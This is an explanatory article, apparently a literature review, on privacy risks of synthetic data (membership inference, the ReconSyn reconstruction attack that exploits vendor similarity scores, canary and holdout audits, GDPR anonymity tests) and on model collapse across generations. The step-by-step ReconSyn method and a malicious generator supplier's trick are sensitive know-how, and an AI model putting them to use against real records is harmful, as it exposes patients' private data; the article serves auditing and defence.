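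More useful synthetic data also leaked more. RealTabFormer and two other generators produced the most useful data and were the most vulnerable to the Gen-LRA attack. The one differentially private generator, at ε = 1, leaked least and produced the least useful data.

### Language-model tables and linked tables

Gen-LRA measures how close records are as rows of numbers and categories, which can miss leaks from generators that write each row as text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes LevAtt, an attack that compares the digits instead. Suppose a patient's bill was $48,217.36 and a synthetic bill is $98,217.36. The amounts are $50,000 apart, but only one digit differs, and the other six are unlikely to match by chance. LevAtt needs only the released data and identified training records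 almost perfectly for some language-model generators. Ward also tests defences that change how the generator chooses its output, though these can reduce fidelity somewhat.

Hospitals usually spread a patient's records across several tables. Maria might have one row in a table of patients, five in a table of admissions and forty in a table of prescriptions. Together these rows might identify her, even though no single prescription does. Ward's MT-MIA attack treats all of a person's linked rows as one network and scores it as a whole. Attacks on one table at a time systematically underestimated how much each person's data leaked.

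### Synthetic text

For text, the nearest equivalent of the coin-toss experiment uses canaries, artificial passages that the researcher plants in the training data. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles, adding about half of a set of 1,000 canaries, each repeated many times. They then had the model write as many new reviews or articles as it had trained on.

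An attacker who could see the probabilities the model gave to each canary's words could identify the canaries it had trained on with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.999. An attacker with only the synthetic text reached 0.62 to 0.74 with the best method, which counted how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model's probabilities.

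The synthetic text leaked information about the training data without copying passages from it. In one test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Longer runs of words from the canaries were rare either way. A scan for copied sentences or names, like the one Witness Data Factory describes, would not detect this leak.

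The stranger a canary was, the better the model memorised it and the easier it was to detect with access to the model. But unlike rare rows in a table, very strange canaries left almost no trace in the released text, because a model prompted for an ordinary film review is unlikely to write anything like them. Among the film reviews, the canaries that left the clearest trace began like normal reviews and ended strangely. The AUC was 0.76 for canaries that began with 30 ordinary words, against 0.67 for canaries that were unusual throughout.

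Discharge letters often follow that pattern. A letter about Maria would probably open with standard phrases about her admission and then describe a course of treatment that nobody else had. The letter would be as exposed as the canaries were only if its text were also repeated, which can happen because clinicians sometimes paste earlier notes into new ones.

Meeus and colleagues gave their attacker four comparison models trained on the same data as the target, but with different canaries. An outsider wouldn't have these models. They intended this as a worst-case test for someone inside the organisation to run before a release. It is weaker evidence about what an outsider could do with the published text.

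Fine-tuning a student model on synthetic text can also make it leak more, even if the developer keeps real records out of the fine-tuning data. Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, fine-tuned open language models on text that other models had written. Attackers then succeeded over 20 percent more often at extracting personal information from the Pythia family of models. Fine-tuning one Pythia model on generated instructions and answers raised the AUC of membership inference against it by over 40 percent. The personal information presumably came from the models' original training data, which fine-tuning had made easier to extract.

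### Mixing real and synthetic images

Companies often add synthetic data to their own real data instead of replacing it. If the company that bought the hospital's records had a few thousand patients of its own, it might expect the synthetic data to hide them. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, found the opposite with images. They trained classifiers on four images from text-to-image generators for every real one, then attacked the classifiers with queries.

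On a dataset of everyday images, adding pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the share of real training images an attacker could identify from 12 to 21.2 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. This attack was much stronger than any of the no-box attacks on tabular data that Ward, Wang and Cheng tested, but it requires access to the trained classifier.

The cause is the same as for Maria and her Fabry disease. Generated images differ slightly but consistently from photographs. With four generated images for every photograph, the average image of each class moves 80 percent of the way from the average photograph to the average generated image. This makes the photographs unusual, so the classifier has to memorise them individually to classify them correctly.

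A dishonest supplier of the image generator can make this worse. One way is to train the generator to add a rare but natural-looking feature to every image of a chosen class, which pushes the real images further from the rest. On a dataset of faces, this raised the attacker's true positive rate from 4 to 26 percent at the same false positive rate. The classifiers were also more accurate than ones trained only on real images, so the buyer would have no reason to complain. Li and colleagues propose an indicator, computed from the real images alone, to identify which datasets a company shouldn't mix.

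The experiments used faces, satellite pictures and everyday images. It is unknown whether the results hold for patient tables, but the mechanism only requires that the synthetic records differ consistently from the real ones and outnumber them.

### Which attackers are realistic

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Stadler and colleagues | The release, the algorithm, 10,000 similar records and the target's record | A rival or researcher, if the maker names its method |
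| Annamalai and colleagues | The release and every other column for everyone in the file | Someone with another release of the same data |
| Gen-LRA | The release, some similar records and the target's record | An insurer, employer or data broker |
| Meeus and colleagues, text only | The release, the target's text and models trained on nearly the same data | An auditor inside the organisation |
| Li and colleagues | Queries to the student model, and the target's image | Any customer of the model |

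An attacker who already has Maria's full record learns little more by finding that it was in a general hospital's training data. If the data came from an HIV clinic, though, the same finding would reveal the secret that she was a patient there. The attack by Annamalai and colleagues infers a fact about her that the attacker didn't already have.

Another defense is to keep the method secret. Ward and colleagues argue that the leakage that matters is what a plausible attacker could exploit, and that a maker can defeat attacks based on shadow models by withholding details of the generator. They cite research that found significant leakage when makers disclosed the architecture. Protecting privacy this way conflicts with documenting provenance, because a label that names the type of generator helps buyers check for hidden traits but also helps attackers choose which kind of model to train. Differential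 privacy removes much of the conflict, because its guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

Makers can also release fewer records or delete unusual patients before generating the synthetic data. Annamalai and colleagues could keep the success rate of attacks on RAP below 60 percent only by releasing about 100 records, with average errors of 47 percent or more. Deleting unusual patients protects them, but the company's diagnostic model is then trained without anyone like Maria.

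A maker might still reasonably cite a failed attack as evidence that its synthetic data protects the source records, but the strength of that evidence depends on which attack failed. Gen-LRA was the best attack on more datasets than any other, yet at least one other attack beat it on about 60 percent of the datasets.

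## Privacy audits of a single release

A hospital that checks its own release has an advantage over the attackers described so far because it knows which patients' records were used to train the generator. It can therefore check its guesses about whether a record was included. A privacy audit uses that knowledge to measure how much one generator or dataset leaks. The simplest audits, which many vendors rely on, only measure how close the synthetic records are to real ones. Stronger audits randomly choose which records to train the generator on, making the audit a controlled experiment.

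### Similarity tests

Suppose the hospital fits the generator to 10,000 of its 20,000 patient records and keeps the other 10,000 as a holdout. A similarity test checks whether the synthetic patients are closer to the source records than the holdout patients are.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the products of twelve vendors and found three measures in wide use:

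- **Identical match share** is the share of synthetic records that exactly duplicate a source record. The dataset passes if this share is no higher than the share of holdout records that duplicate a source record.
- **Distance to closest record** is the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest source record. The hospital sorts these distances and takes the 5th percentile, the value that only the closest 5 percent fall below. The dataset passes if this value is at least as large as the same figure for the holdout.
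- **Nearest-neighbour distance ratio** divides the distance to the nearest source record by the distance to the second nearest. A ratio near zero means that a synthetic record sits right beside one real patient and far from everyone else, as a copy of an outlier would. The test again compares 5th percentiles.

Ganev and De Cristofaro tried these rules on deliberately absurd releases. In one, the synthetic dataset is an exact copy of the holdout. Its distances to the source records are the same as the holdout's, so it passes all three tests, even though the hospital would be publishing 10,000 real patients' files.

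In another, the dataset contains every outlier in the source records, shifted by a tiny amount, plus five copies of one bland record for every source record. If the hospital had 500 outliers, it would release 500 near-copies alongside 50,000 copies of the bland record. The near-copies would make up only 1 percent of the release, so a test based on the 5th percentile would miss them. Because they are shifted, there would also be no exact matches to count.

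The tests can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that distance to closest record overstates the risk where real records cluster. If the hospital has 400 very similar diabetic men, a synthetic diabetic man will be close to several of them even if the generator learned nothing from any particular one. In their later paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro note that scores can also vary a lot between samples from the same generator and between random choices of holdout.

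Ordinary generators also pass the tests while leaking private information. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) used three generators on three public datasets to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed all three tests. The team then ran a strong membership inference attack against the 100 people who looked most exposed in each combination. In most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of them.

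A Bayesian network fitted to British census records had the most failures, with 12 percent of its datasets failing at least one test. Discarding those datasets wouldn't have helped, because the attack did just as well on the ones that passed.

The team also attacked all 1,000 source records in one combination to see whether only outliers were at risk. Every dataset passed the tests, yet the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them.

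The most exposed person in the study shows why distances miss this kind of leak. Only one person in the Adult dataset has "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. When CTGAN trained on that person's record, 92 percent of the synthetic datasets included the value, and without the record none did. An attacker only has to look for the country, just as one could look for Fabry disease to learn about Maria. But a distance measure gives every column the same weight, so one rare value hardly affects it. The synthetic records with the rare country weren't the closest ones to the real person.

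Yao and colleagues tried to fix the test by using other percentiles, from 0 to 10, but the datasets they checked still passed. They also tried the average distance as a score, treating a more distant dataset as safer. Across ten datasets from each of two diffusion models, the correlation between distance and the attack's success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. A positive correlation means that the datasets that looked safer tended to leak more, though ten datasets are too few to support a firm conclusion.

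Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*. Several of them work at Aindo, the vendor with the Europrivacy certificate. They mixed growing proportions of real records into synthetic datasets, deliberately overfitted generators and varied the privacy budget. Most of the measures they tested rose consistently as they added risk.

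The two studies are compatible because they concern different amounts of leakage. Copying a tenth of the source records moves an average or a percentile, but exposing one person from the Netherlands doesn't. Yao and colleagues accept that distance measures catch the most severe cases, such as a release made mostly of copies. A hospital could sensibly run a similarity test to catch a generator that has memorised its files, and should hold back any dataset that fails. A pass is very little evidence that Maria's data is protected.

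### When the scores leak

Ganev and De Cristofaro also found that an attacker can learn far more from the exact similarity scores that many vendors show to customers than from the synthetic data.

To find out whether Maria was a patient, the attacker asks the vendor's platform for the identical match share of a synthetic dataset, adds her record to the dataset, and asks again. If the number of matches goes up, her record was among the source records. In the experiments this attack was always right and took less than a second. Three established attacks took between 1 and 124 hours on the same target and mostly scored AUCs below 0.66. An attacker who knows all of Maria's record except her diagnosis can submit one version for each possible diagnosis and see which one matches.

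ReconSyn, the stronger attack in the paper, recovers whole records without starting from anybody's details:

1. The attacker generates synthetic data and looks for small, isolated clusters, which is where outliers are likely to be.
2. The attacker submits a candidate record from one of these clusters together with, for example, 100 copies of a common record whose distance is already known. The combined score then gives away the candidate's exact distance to the nearest source record. A distance of zero means that the candidate is a real record.
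3. If the candidate is close but not exact, the attacker changes one column at a time. When a change makes the distance larger, that column was already right. The attacker tries other values in the remaining columns until the distance reaches zero.

ReconSyn recovered between 78 and 100 percent of the outliers on every dataset and generator, without any false matches. It needed at most 5,000 samples from a single generator, and each stage took less than a day on a 16-processor machine. For images of handwritten digits, step 2 alone recovered nothing, but step 3 recovered at least 80 percent of the outliers.

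Differential privacy in the generator didn't stop the attack. With ε at 0.1 or 1 on a small version of the Adult dataset, ReconSyn recovered more than 95 percent of the outliers. It also recovered about 79 percent of all the source records when the generator only picked random values for each column. That generator could leak almost nothing, so nearly all the information must have come from the scores.

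The risk depends mostly on how many scores the attacker can request. When the attacker had one synthetic dataset and one set of scores, ReconSyn found 8 to 17 percent of the outliers in the small Adult dataset, but only 13 to 32 percent of its guesses were right. It found none in the other datasets. A hospital that emails one file with its scores therefore takes much less risk than a platform that recalculates scores on request.

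Adding noise to the scores uses up privacy budget every time a customer generates data, which conflicts with a promise of unlimited data. A vendor could hide the scores and report only pass or fail, but customers would have to trust the vendor. Ganev and De Cristofaro believe a determined attacker could still extract approximate records from the pass or fail results. Ganev worked for Hazy, a synthetic data vendor, when they did the research.

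Some vendors also delete synthetic records that come too close to a source record, and the deletions can help reveal where the source records are. In a two-column example, Ganev and De Cristofaro sampled 100,000 datasets and plotted the ones that passed the tests after this filtering. Each isolated source record showed up as a hole among the synthetic points. This method doesn't scale to tables with many columns unless the attacker is looking for particular records.

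### Planted records and a lower bound on ε

A maker who claims a value of ε makes a prediction that an auditor can test. If δ is zero, an attacker's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

If an attack catches 10 percent of the source records while wrongly flagging 1 percent of outsiders, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The audit gives a lower limit on ε, while the mathematical proof gives an upper limit. If a hospital had promised ε = 1, the lower limit would be above the upper one, which means there is a mistake in the proof or the software. Auditors have found real bugs this way.

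To estimate the two rates directly, an auditor has to train the generator hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to train it only once by testing many records at the same time. The hospital would proceed as follows:

1. It invents, say, 1,000 fictitious patients to serve as canaries.
2. It tosses a coin for each one, and adds those that come up heads to the real records.
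3. It trains the generator once on the combined records.
4. It gives each canary a score for how strongly the generator seems to have learned it.
5. It guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest scores weren't. It can decline to guess about the rest.
6. It counts the correct guesses.

If the generator satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the same limit that applies to an attacker who starts at even odds. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than to get that many heads by tossing a coin once per guess, if the coin lands heads with that maximum probability. At ε = 1 the limit is 73 percent, or about 730 correct guesses out of 1,000. Luck could raise the total to about 755, but if the hospital scores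 800, the claim of ε = 1 is almost certainly false.

The lower bound an audit can place on ε depends on both the number of guesses and the share that are right. If 75 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that ε is at least about 0.7. If 750 of 1,000 are right, the bound rises to about 0.98. It would approach 1.1 as the number of guesses grew, if 75 percent were still right.

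An audit of this kind can hardly test a large claimed ε. If all 1,000 guesses are right, which is the worst result the hospital could get, the audit shows only that ε is at least about 5.8. To contradict a claim of ε = 8, like the one Witness Data Factory makes for its language models, an auditor would need about 9,000 guesses, all correct. A company could therefore falsely claim ε = 8 and pass an audit with 1,000 canaries, even if its generator had memorised all of them.

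Adding more canaries isn't a simple solution. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits trade some of their power to detect leaks for speed, and that they lose more power as the number of canaries grows, partly because the canaries depend on each other. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) explains that auditors can also get a tighter limit by estimating μ, the Gaussian parameter that can replace ε in a privacy report.

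Steinke and colleagues tried their method on an image classifier whose training had a proven limit of ε ≤ 4. With access to the model's weights at every training step, they found that ε was at least 1.8. The true value could be anywhere between the two, since the proof may be too pessimistic, the attack too weak, or both. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5 percent.

An audit's result can depend on the choice of canaries. An auditor who planted the highly unusual passages that Meeus and colleagues tested, and searched only the synthetic text, could approve a release that leaks other records. Designing suitable canaries takes knowledge of both the data and the attacks. Canaries must also be planted before training, so a buyer can't use them to check an existing file.

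### The holdout audit

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, mostly at Google, June 2026) presents an audit that uses real records in place of canaries. The auditor needs the source records, a holdout and the synthetic data, but not the generator.

1. Toss a coin for each real record to decide whether it goes into the source records or the holdout.
2. Find features that appear in only one record across both halves, such as a particular phone number.
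3. Generate synthetic data from the source half.
4. Count how many of these rare features appear in the synthetic data, and note which half each one came from.
5. Compare the halves.

If the generator learned nothing specific about the source records, each match is equally likely to come from either half. If clearly more matches come from the source half, that is evidence of leakage. The method works with any synthetic data generator, including a language model that rewrites records one at a time.

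The holdout matches are phantom disclosures. Amin and colleagues give several reasons why a generator might reproduce a phone number from the holdout half. It may have learned that most patients share an area code, which improves the odds of hitting a real number, or it may have known the format of phone numbers before training. A language model may also have been pretrained on web pages containing the person's details. The auditor doesn't need to know which of these happened, because the coin tosses make them equally likely in both halves.

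The researchers applied the audit to a dataset of 55,940 fictitious financial documents that makers of privacy tools use for testing. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small open language model with a billion parameters, on half of the documents and used it to generate 100,000 new ones. They then used a Google tool to search for personal identifiers such as names and account numbers. Of the identifiers that belonged to only one document, 763 appeared in the synthetic data, 492 from the half used for fine-tuning and 271 from the half held out.

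Of the 763 matches, 271 (36 percent) came from documents that the model never trained on. A similar number of the 492 source matches were probably coincidences too, which leaves about 221 that the fine-tuning explains. An audit without a holdout would have reported all 763 as leaks.

The source half supplied 492 of the 763 matches, or 64.5 percent. To allow for luck, the auditor subtracts a margin:

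p̂ = (T − √(½ · ln(1/α) · Σ dᵢ²)) / ℓ

Here T is the number of matches from the source half, ℓ is the total number of matches, dᵢ is the number of matches from document i, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, set at 5 percent. The margin would be about 34 matches if each match came from a different document, but some documents supplied several. Matches from the same document aren't independent evidence, so the margin was about 42, which gives p̂ = 0.590. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that a match had at least a 59 percent chance of coming from the source half, compared with 50 percent for a generator that had learned nothing specific.

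The same formula that limits an attacker's correct guesses turns this into a lower limit on ε:

ε ≥ ln(0.590 / 0.410) ≈ 0.36

This figure is low for a model trained without any privacy protection, and it reflects what the audit looked for. The researchers also tried guessing which half each document came from. For the same synthetic data, the lower limit was 0.24 when they compared documents by meaning, 0.65 by identifiers and 3.24 by long sequences of words. A maker who reported only the lowest of these would make the release look much safer.

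The team then repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 10. Only 26 identifiers matched, 15 from the source half and 11 from the holdout. A fair coin comes up heads at least 15 times in 26 tosses about 28 percent of the time, so the audit found no evidence of leakage. But 26 matches are too few to rule out much. The result is compatible with a source share as high as about 74 percent, which would correspond to an ε of about 1 for this kind of match. Matches from the holdout also fell, from 271 to 11, so the private model seems to have become worse at producing realistic identifiers in general, as well as at repeating the ones it had seen.

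### Rewritten text that passes a scan

The paper's most worrying result comes from an experiment on rewriting. The researchers sampled 100,000 reader comments from the New York Times website, split them in half, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each comment in the source half, with instructions not to reuse exact sentences or include personal information.

Only 35 identifiers appeared in just one of the original comments, and a scan found none of them in the rewrites. The makers could have truthfully reported a clean scan at that point, but they did not stop there.

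A search for sequences of 11 to 20 words found 1,368 matches, of which 1,358 came from the source half. Despite this imbalance, p̂ was only 0.308, well below the 0.5 needed to show leakage. The formula gives a conservative estimate here because the matches came in clumps. One copied passage of 60 words contains 455 overlapping sequences of those lengths, so a few copied passages could account for nearly all the matches.

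The researchers then compared the comments by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They took the 5 percent of comments least like the others and scored each one by how closely it resembled its nearest synthetic comment. This score separated the source half from the holdout with an AUC of 0.93 and gave a lower limit on ε of 5.28. The canary audit of Meeus and colleagues, run on the same data, had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing.

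One of the original comments asked whether football's governing body would cancel championships won by Colombian clubs that drug traffickers had owned. The nearest synthetic comment made the same point about the same clubs in different words. A hospital that had a model rewrite its discharge letters would face the same problem.

Rewriting doesn't reliably remove identifiers either. When the researchers gave Gemini the same instructions for a set of LinkedIn job advertisements, its output contained 121 unique identifiers, 116 of them from the source half.

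The holdout audit needs only one round of training, and its results refer to real records that a decision-maker can inspect. But the hospital must keep some of its records away from the generator, which hurts most when it has few patients with a rare disease. The audit can also miss leaks that a canary audit detects. On one dataset of fictitious personal profiles, the canary audit had an AUC of 0.56 for a model fine-tuned without privacy protection, while the holdout audit's word-sequence and meaning scores had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.50.

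If the hospital didn't split its records at random, an auditor has to use whatever groups exist. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares the usual audits to randomised controlled trials. It compares its own method, which uses fixed groups of members and non-members, to an observational study. Suppose the source records are from 2024 and the only spare records are from 2025, when a new drug came into use. An attacker could tell the groups apart by the drug even if nothing had leaked, so the method corrects its estimate for differences between the groups.

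### Matching attacks to legal risks

To support a legal claim of anonymity, an auditor has to connect these measurements to the law. In 2014 a working party of European data protection authorities named three risks that anonymisation has to prevent: singling out, linkability and inference. The ICO also expects organisations to address all three.

In *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, Ganev and De Cristofaro pair each risk with a kind of attack. The table applies their pairing to the hospital.

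| Legal risk | What it means for Maria | Attack that tests for it | What the attack can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Someone isolates her record from everyone else's | Differencing: compare the results with and without her record | A synthetic row with a combination of details that only she has |
| Linkability | Someone connects two records about her | Membership inference | Someone matching the synthetic rows directly to an outside database |
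| Inference | Someone works out her diagnosis from other facts | Attribute inference | Conclusions about groups, which the pairing deliberately leaves out |

Reconstruction involves all three risks, since an attacker who recovers Maria's whole record has singled her out, can link the record to others, and has her diagnosis without needing to infer it. That is why Ganev and De Cristofaro think a dataset can't count as anonymous just because it passed similarity tests.

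For inference, they count only what an attacker learns because Maria's record was in the data, not general findings such as welders' higher risk of lung disease.

People disagree about which attackers count as reasonably likely under the GDPR. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues argue that attackers rarely have the generator access that stronger attacks need, so they test only attackers who have the synthetic data and some background knowledge. Ganev and De Cristofaro answer that many products now let customers query the generator, and that the ICO asks organisations to imagine a competent, motivated intruder with suitable resources. Both positions are reasonable because releases differ, and the weaker attacker fits an emailed file while an interactive platform calls for the stronger one.

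Even with the pairing, how much risk is acceptable remains a judgment call. Boudewijn and colleagues recommend simulating attacks for each risk because the results are easier to put in context.

### Why failing proves more than passing

If 492 of 763 matches come from the source half, the evidence of a leak doesn't depend on how sophisticated the audit was. The coin tosses rule out every explanation other than a leak or chance, and the margin in the formula keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The hospital could later find a better attack and raise its estimate of the leak, but no later discovery would invalidate this evidence. However, a hospital that runs several audits needs a stricter threshold for each, because three independent tests at 5 percent have a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

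A pass depends on the auditor's choices. The attack may have been too weak, as with the canaries that left no trace in the text. There may have been too few matches to show a difference, as with the 26 identifiers in the private financial documents. Or the auditor may have looked for the wrong thing, as with the New York Times comments, where the scan for identifiers was clean but the comparison by meaning was close to perfect.

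Amin and colleagues still find a pass informative when the audit finds few matches and tests for the kinds of leak that worry the hospital. That seems right, provided the hospital reports what it looked for, how many records it tested, and what access it assumed an attacker would have. Without those details, a buyer can't tell a careful audit from a similarity test.

A pass applies only to the release the auditor tested, not to a larger sample from the same generator. A maker can also easily generate datasets until one passes, because scores vary from sample to sample. The dataset that passes may be no safer than those that failed.

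## Training on model output over several generations

An audit of one release can't detect model collapse, because collapse builds up over a chain of models. Suppose the hospital fits a generator to its 10,000 patient files this year, and next year fits a new generator to the records the first one produced. Each synthetic dataset could closely match its generator's training data while the datasets drift further from the real patient data over the chain. How far they drift depends mainly on how the hospital uses the real files after the first year.

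### What happens to the real data

The hospital could discard the real files and fit each new generator only to the previous generator's output, which researchers call replacement. Or it could add each new batch of synthetic records to the existing files and fit the next generator to the whole pool, which is called accumulation. If the hospital adds 10,000 synthetic records a year, the real files make up only a tenth of the pool after nine years, but all of them are still in it.

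A growing pool eventually costs too much to train on in full, so a developer may use fixed-size sampling, which means drawing a random sample of the same size for each new model. If the hospital drew 10,000 records from its nine-year pool, only about 1,000 would come from real patients.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Replacing the training data with model output in each generation degrades the model even when the model is simple and the fitting is done perfectly. Suppose the hospital models its patients' blood pressure as a bell curve with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20, so the variance is 400. It draws 100 values from the curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats the process with each new curve.

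Maximum likelihood sets the new mean to the average of the 100 values, and the new variance to their average squared distance from that average. Any 100 values lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. For n values, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the true one, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. After t generations,

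expected variance = 400 × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With n = 100, the curve loses an average of 1 percent of its variance per generation. After 100 generations it has about 37 percent left, which gives a standard deviation of about 12. If the mean stayed at 130, the share of patients with a reading above 180 would fall from one in 160 to one in 55,000.

The mean drifts away from 130 because each fit carries over the previous one's sampling error and adds its own. The expected squared drift equals the variance the curve has lost, so after 100 generations the mean is typically about 16 points off.

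The 37 percent is also an average, and a few chains that keep much more of their variance raise it. A typical chain keeps only about 13 percent. The standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, removes the shrinkage on average, but a typical chain still ends up with about 36 percent of its original variance.

More data slows this down. With 10,000 values per generation, the curve would keep 99 percent of its variance after 100 generations, so a hospital that refits once a year would hardly notice. Rare conditions disappear much sooner. Even if every generator reproduces the rates in its data perfectly, a condition found in one patient in 10,000 will be gone after five generations in about 73 percent of chains, and after ten in about 84 percent. A condition that starts with 12 patients disappears within ten generations in about 13 percent of chains.

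If the hospital instead kept its first 100 real readings and refitted the curve each time to all the real and synthetic readings so far, the expected variance would never fall below 98 percent of the true value, however many generations followed. Turgeman and Tirer proved that this limit holds for any amount of added synthetic data.

### Why accumulation limits the error

The company's diagnostic model learns to predict an outcome from known facts, so regression is a closer match to its situation. Suppose a linear model predicts blood pressure from d facts about each of T patients, and σ² is the variance of the part that those facts can't explain. The first model, trained on real data, has an expected squared error of

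σ²d / (T − d − 1)

beyond the unavoidable noise. With 1,000 patients and 32 facts, that is about 3 percent of σ². Each later model keeps the same patients but takes their blood pressures from its predecessor's predictions, with fresh noise added.

*Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) proves that under replacement, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error. Under accumulation, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

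Let w₀ be the true coefficients, wₙ the nth model's coefficients, and eₙ the error that noise in the nth batch of data causes when a model trains on that batch alone. Under replacement, wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The errors are independent, with mean zero and the same expected squared size, so the nth model's expected squared error is n times the first model's.

Under accumulation, the pool holds n − 1 older batches and one new one. The best fit to the older batches is wₙ₋₁, by definition, and the best fit to the new batch is wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The patients are the same in every batch, so the best fit to the whole pool is the plain average over the batches:

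wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + eₙ] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

When each new batch is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, the nth batch contributes 1/n² as much squared error as it would under replacement. After ten generations, the total squared error is 1.55 times the first generation's, compared with 10 times under replacement.

The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. If the hospital discarded the real data but made each synthetic batch as large as the accumulated pool would have been, the error would still grow without limit, though slowly. It would be roughly 2.9 times the first error after ten generations and 5.2 times after a hundred.

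An error that stays within a limit can still be much larger than it would have been with real data. Ten batches of real measurements would have cut the error to a tenth of its initial value, so the model trained on accumulated data has about 15 times the error it could have had. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse by comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and this result would count as collapse under that definition. The proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues also assumes that the model has the right form and that every generation reuses the same real patients.

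### Experiments with neural networks

Model collapse became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In an earlier preprint, the team had fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned successive models on their predecessors' output.

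*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes real but limited damage. The models' perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly they predict it, rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later models also began to write things that the first model would never have produced.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation. They trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for its successor. The table gives the prediction error (cross-entropy) on held-out stories.

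| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Tenth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

An error of 1.82 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 16 percent. By the tenth model under replacement, this had fallen to about 5 percent. When the team replaced the stories with a growing pool of purely synthetic text, the error still rose, reaching 2.18 by the fourth GPT-2 model. So the original stories made the difference, rather than the size of the pool. The small improvement under accumulation is less informative, because those models also trained for more steps.

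Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At a temperature of T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.3, an option with a 10 percent chance against a 90 percent alternative drops to about 0.07 percent. Repeating this for a few generations removes nearly everything unusual, and the tenth model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 19,000. Accumulation protected the models even at this setting.

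The "real" data in these experiments was synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The experiments therefore tested whether successive generations of models keep what was in the first dataset, wherever that dataset came from.

The results for other kinds of data were less clear-cut. Under replacement, models that generate the shapes of molecules got much worse with the first synthetic batch and then stayed at about that level, while accumulation kept their error roughly constant. Models trained on 200,000 photographs of celebrities eventually generated essentially the same face every time under replacement. Accumulation preserved major differences between faces, but the error still rose slowly and the faces lost details such as glasses.

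Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added fixed-size sampling to the comparison in *Collapse or Thrive*. They tested all three methods on bell curves, kernel density estimation (a kind of smoothed histogram) and the fine-tuning of language models. In every case, replacement led to collapse, accumulation kept the models stable, and fixed-size samples made them gradually worse. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include three members of the same team, say the error with fixed-size samples appears to stabilise, but that nobody had proved it does.

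### How a tiny synthetic share can matter

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more pessimistic result. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, a training set that is only 0.1 percent synthetic can stop a model from improving as its developer adds data. Larger models are generally affected more, although the theory predicts that very large ones, past the size at which they can fit their training data exactly, become more robust. The team confirmed the theory in small experiments, including some with simulated data and some with shallow networks trained on handwritten digits.

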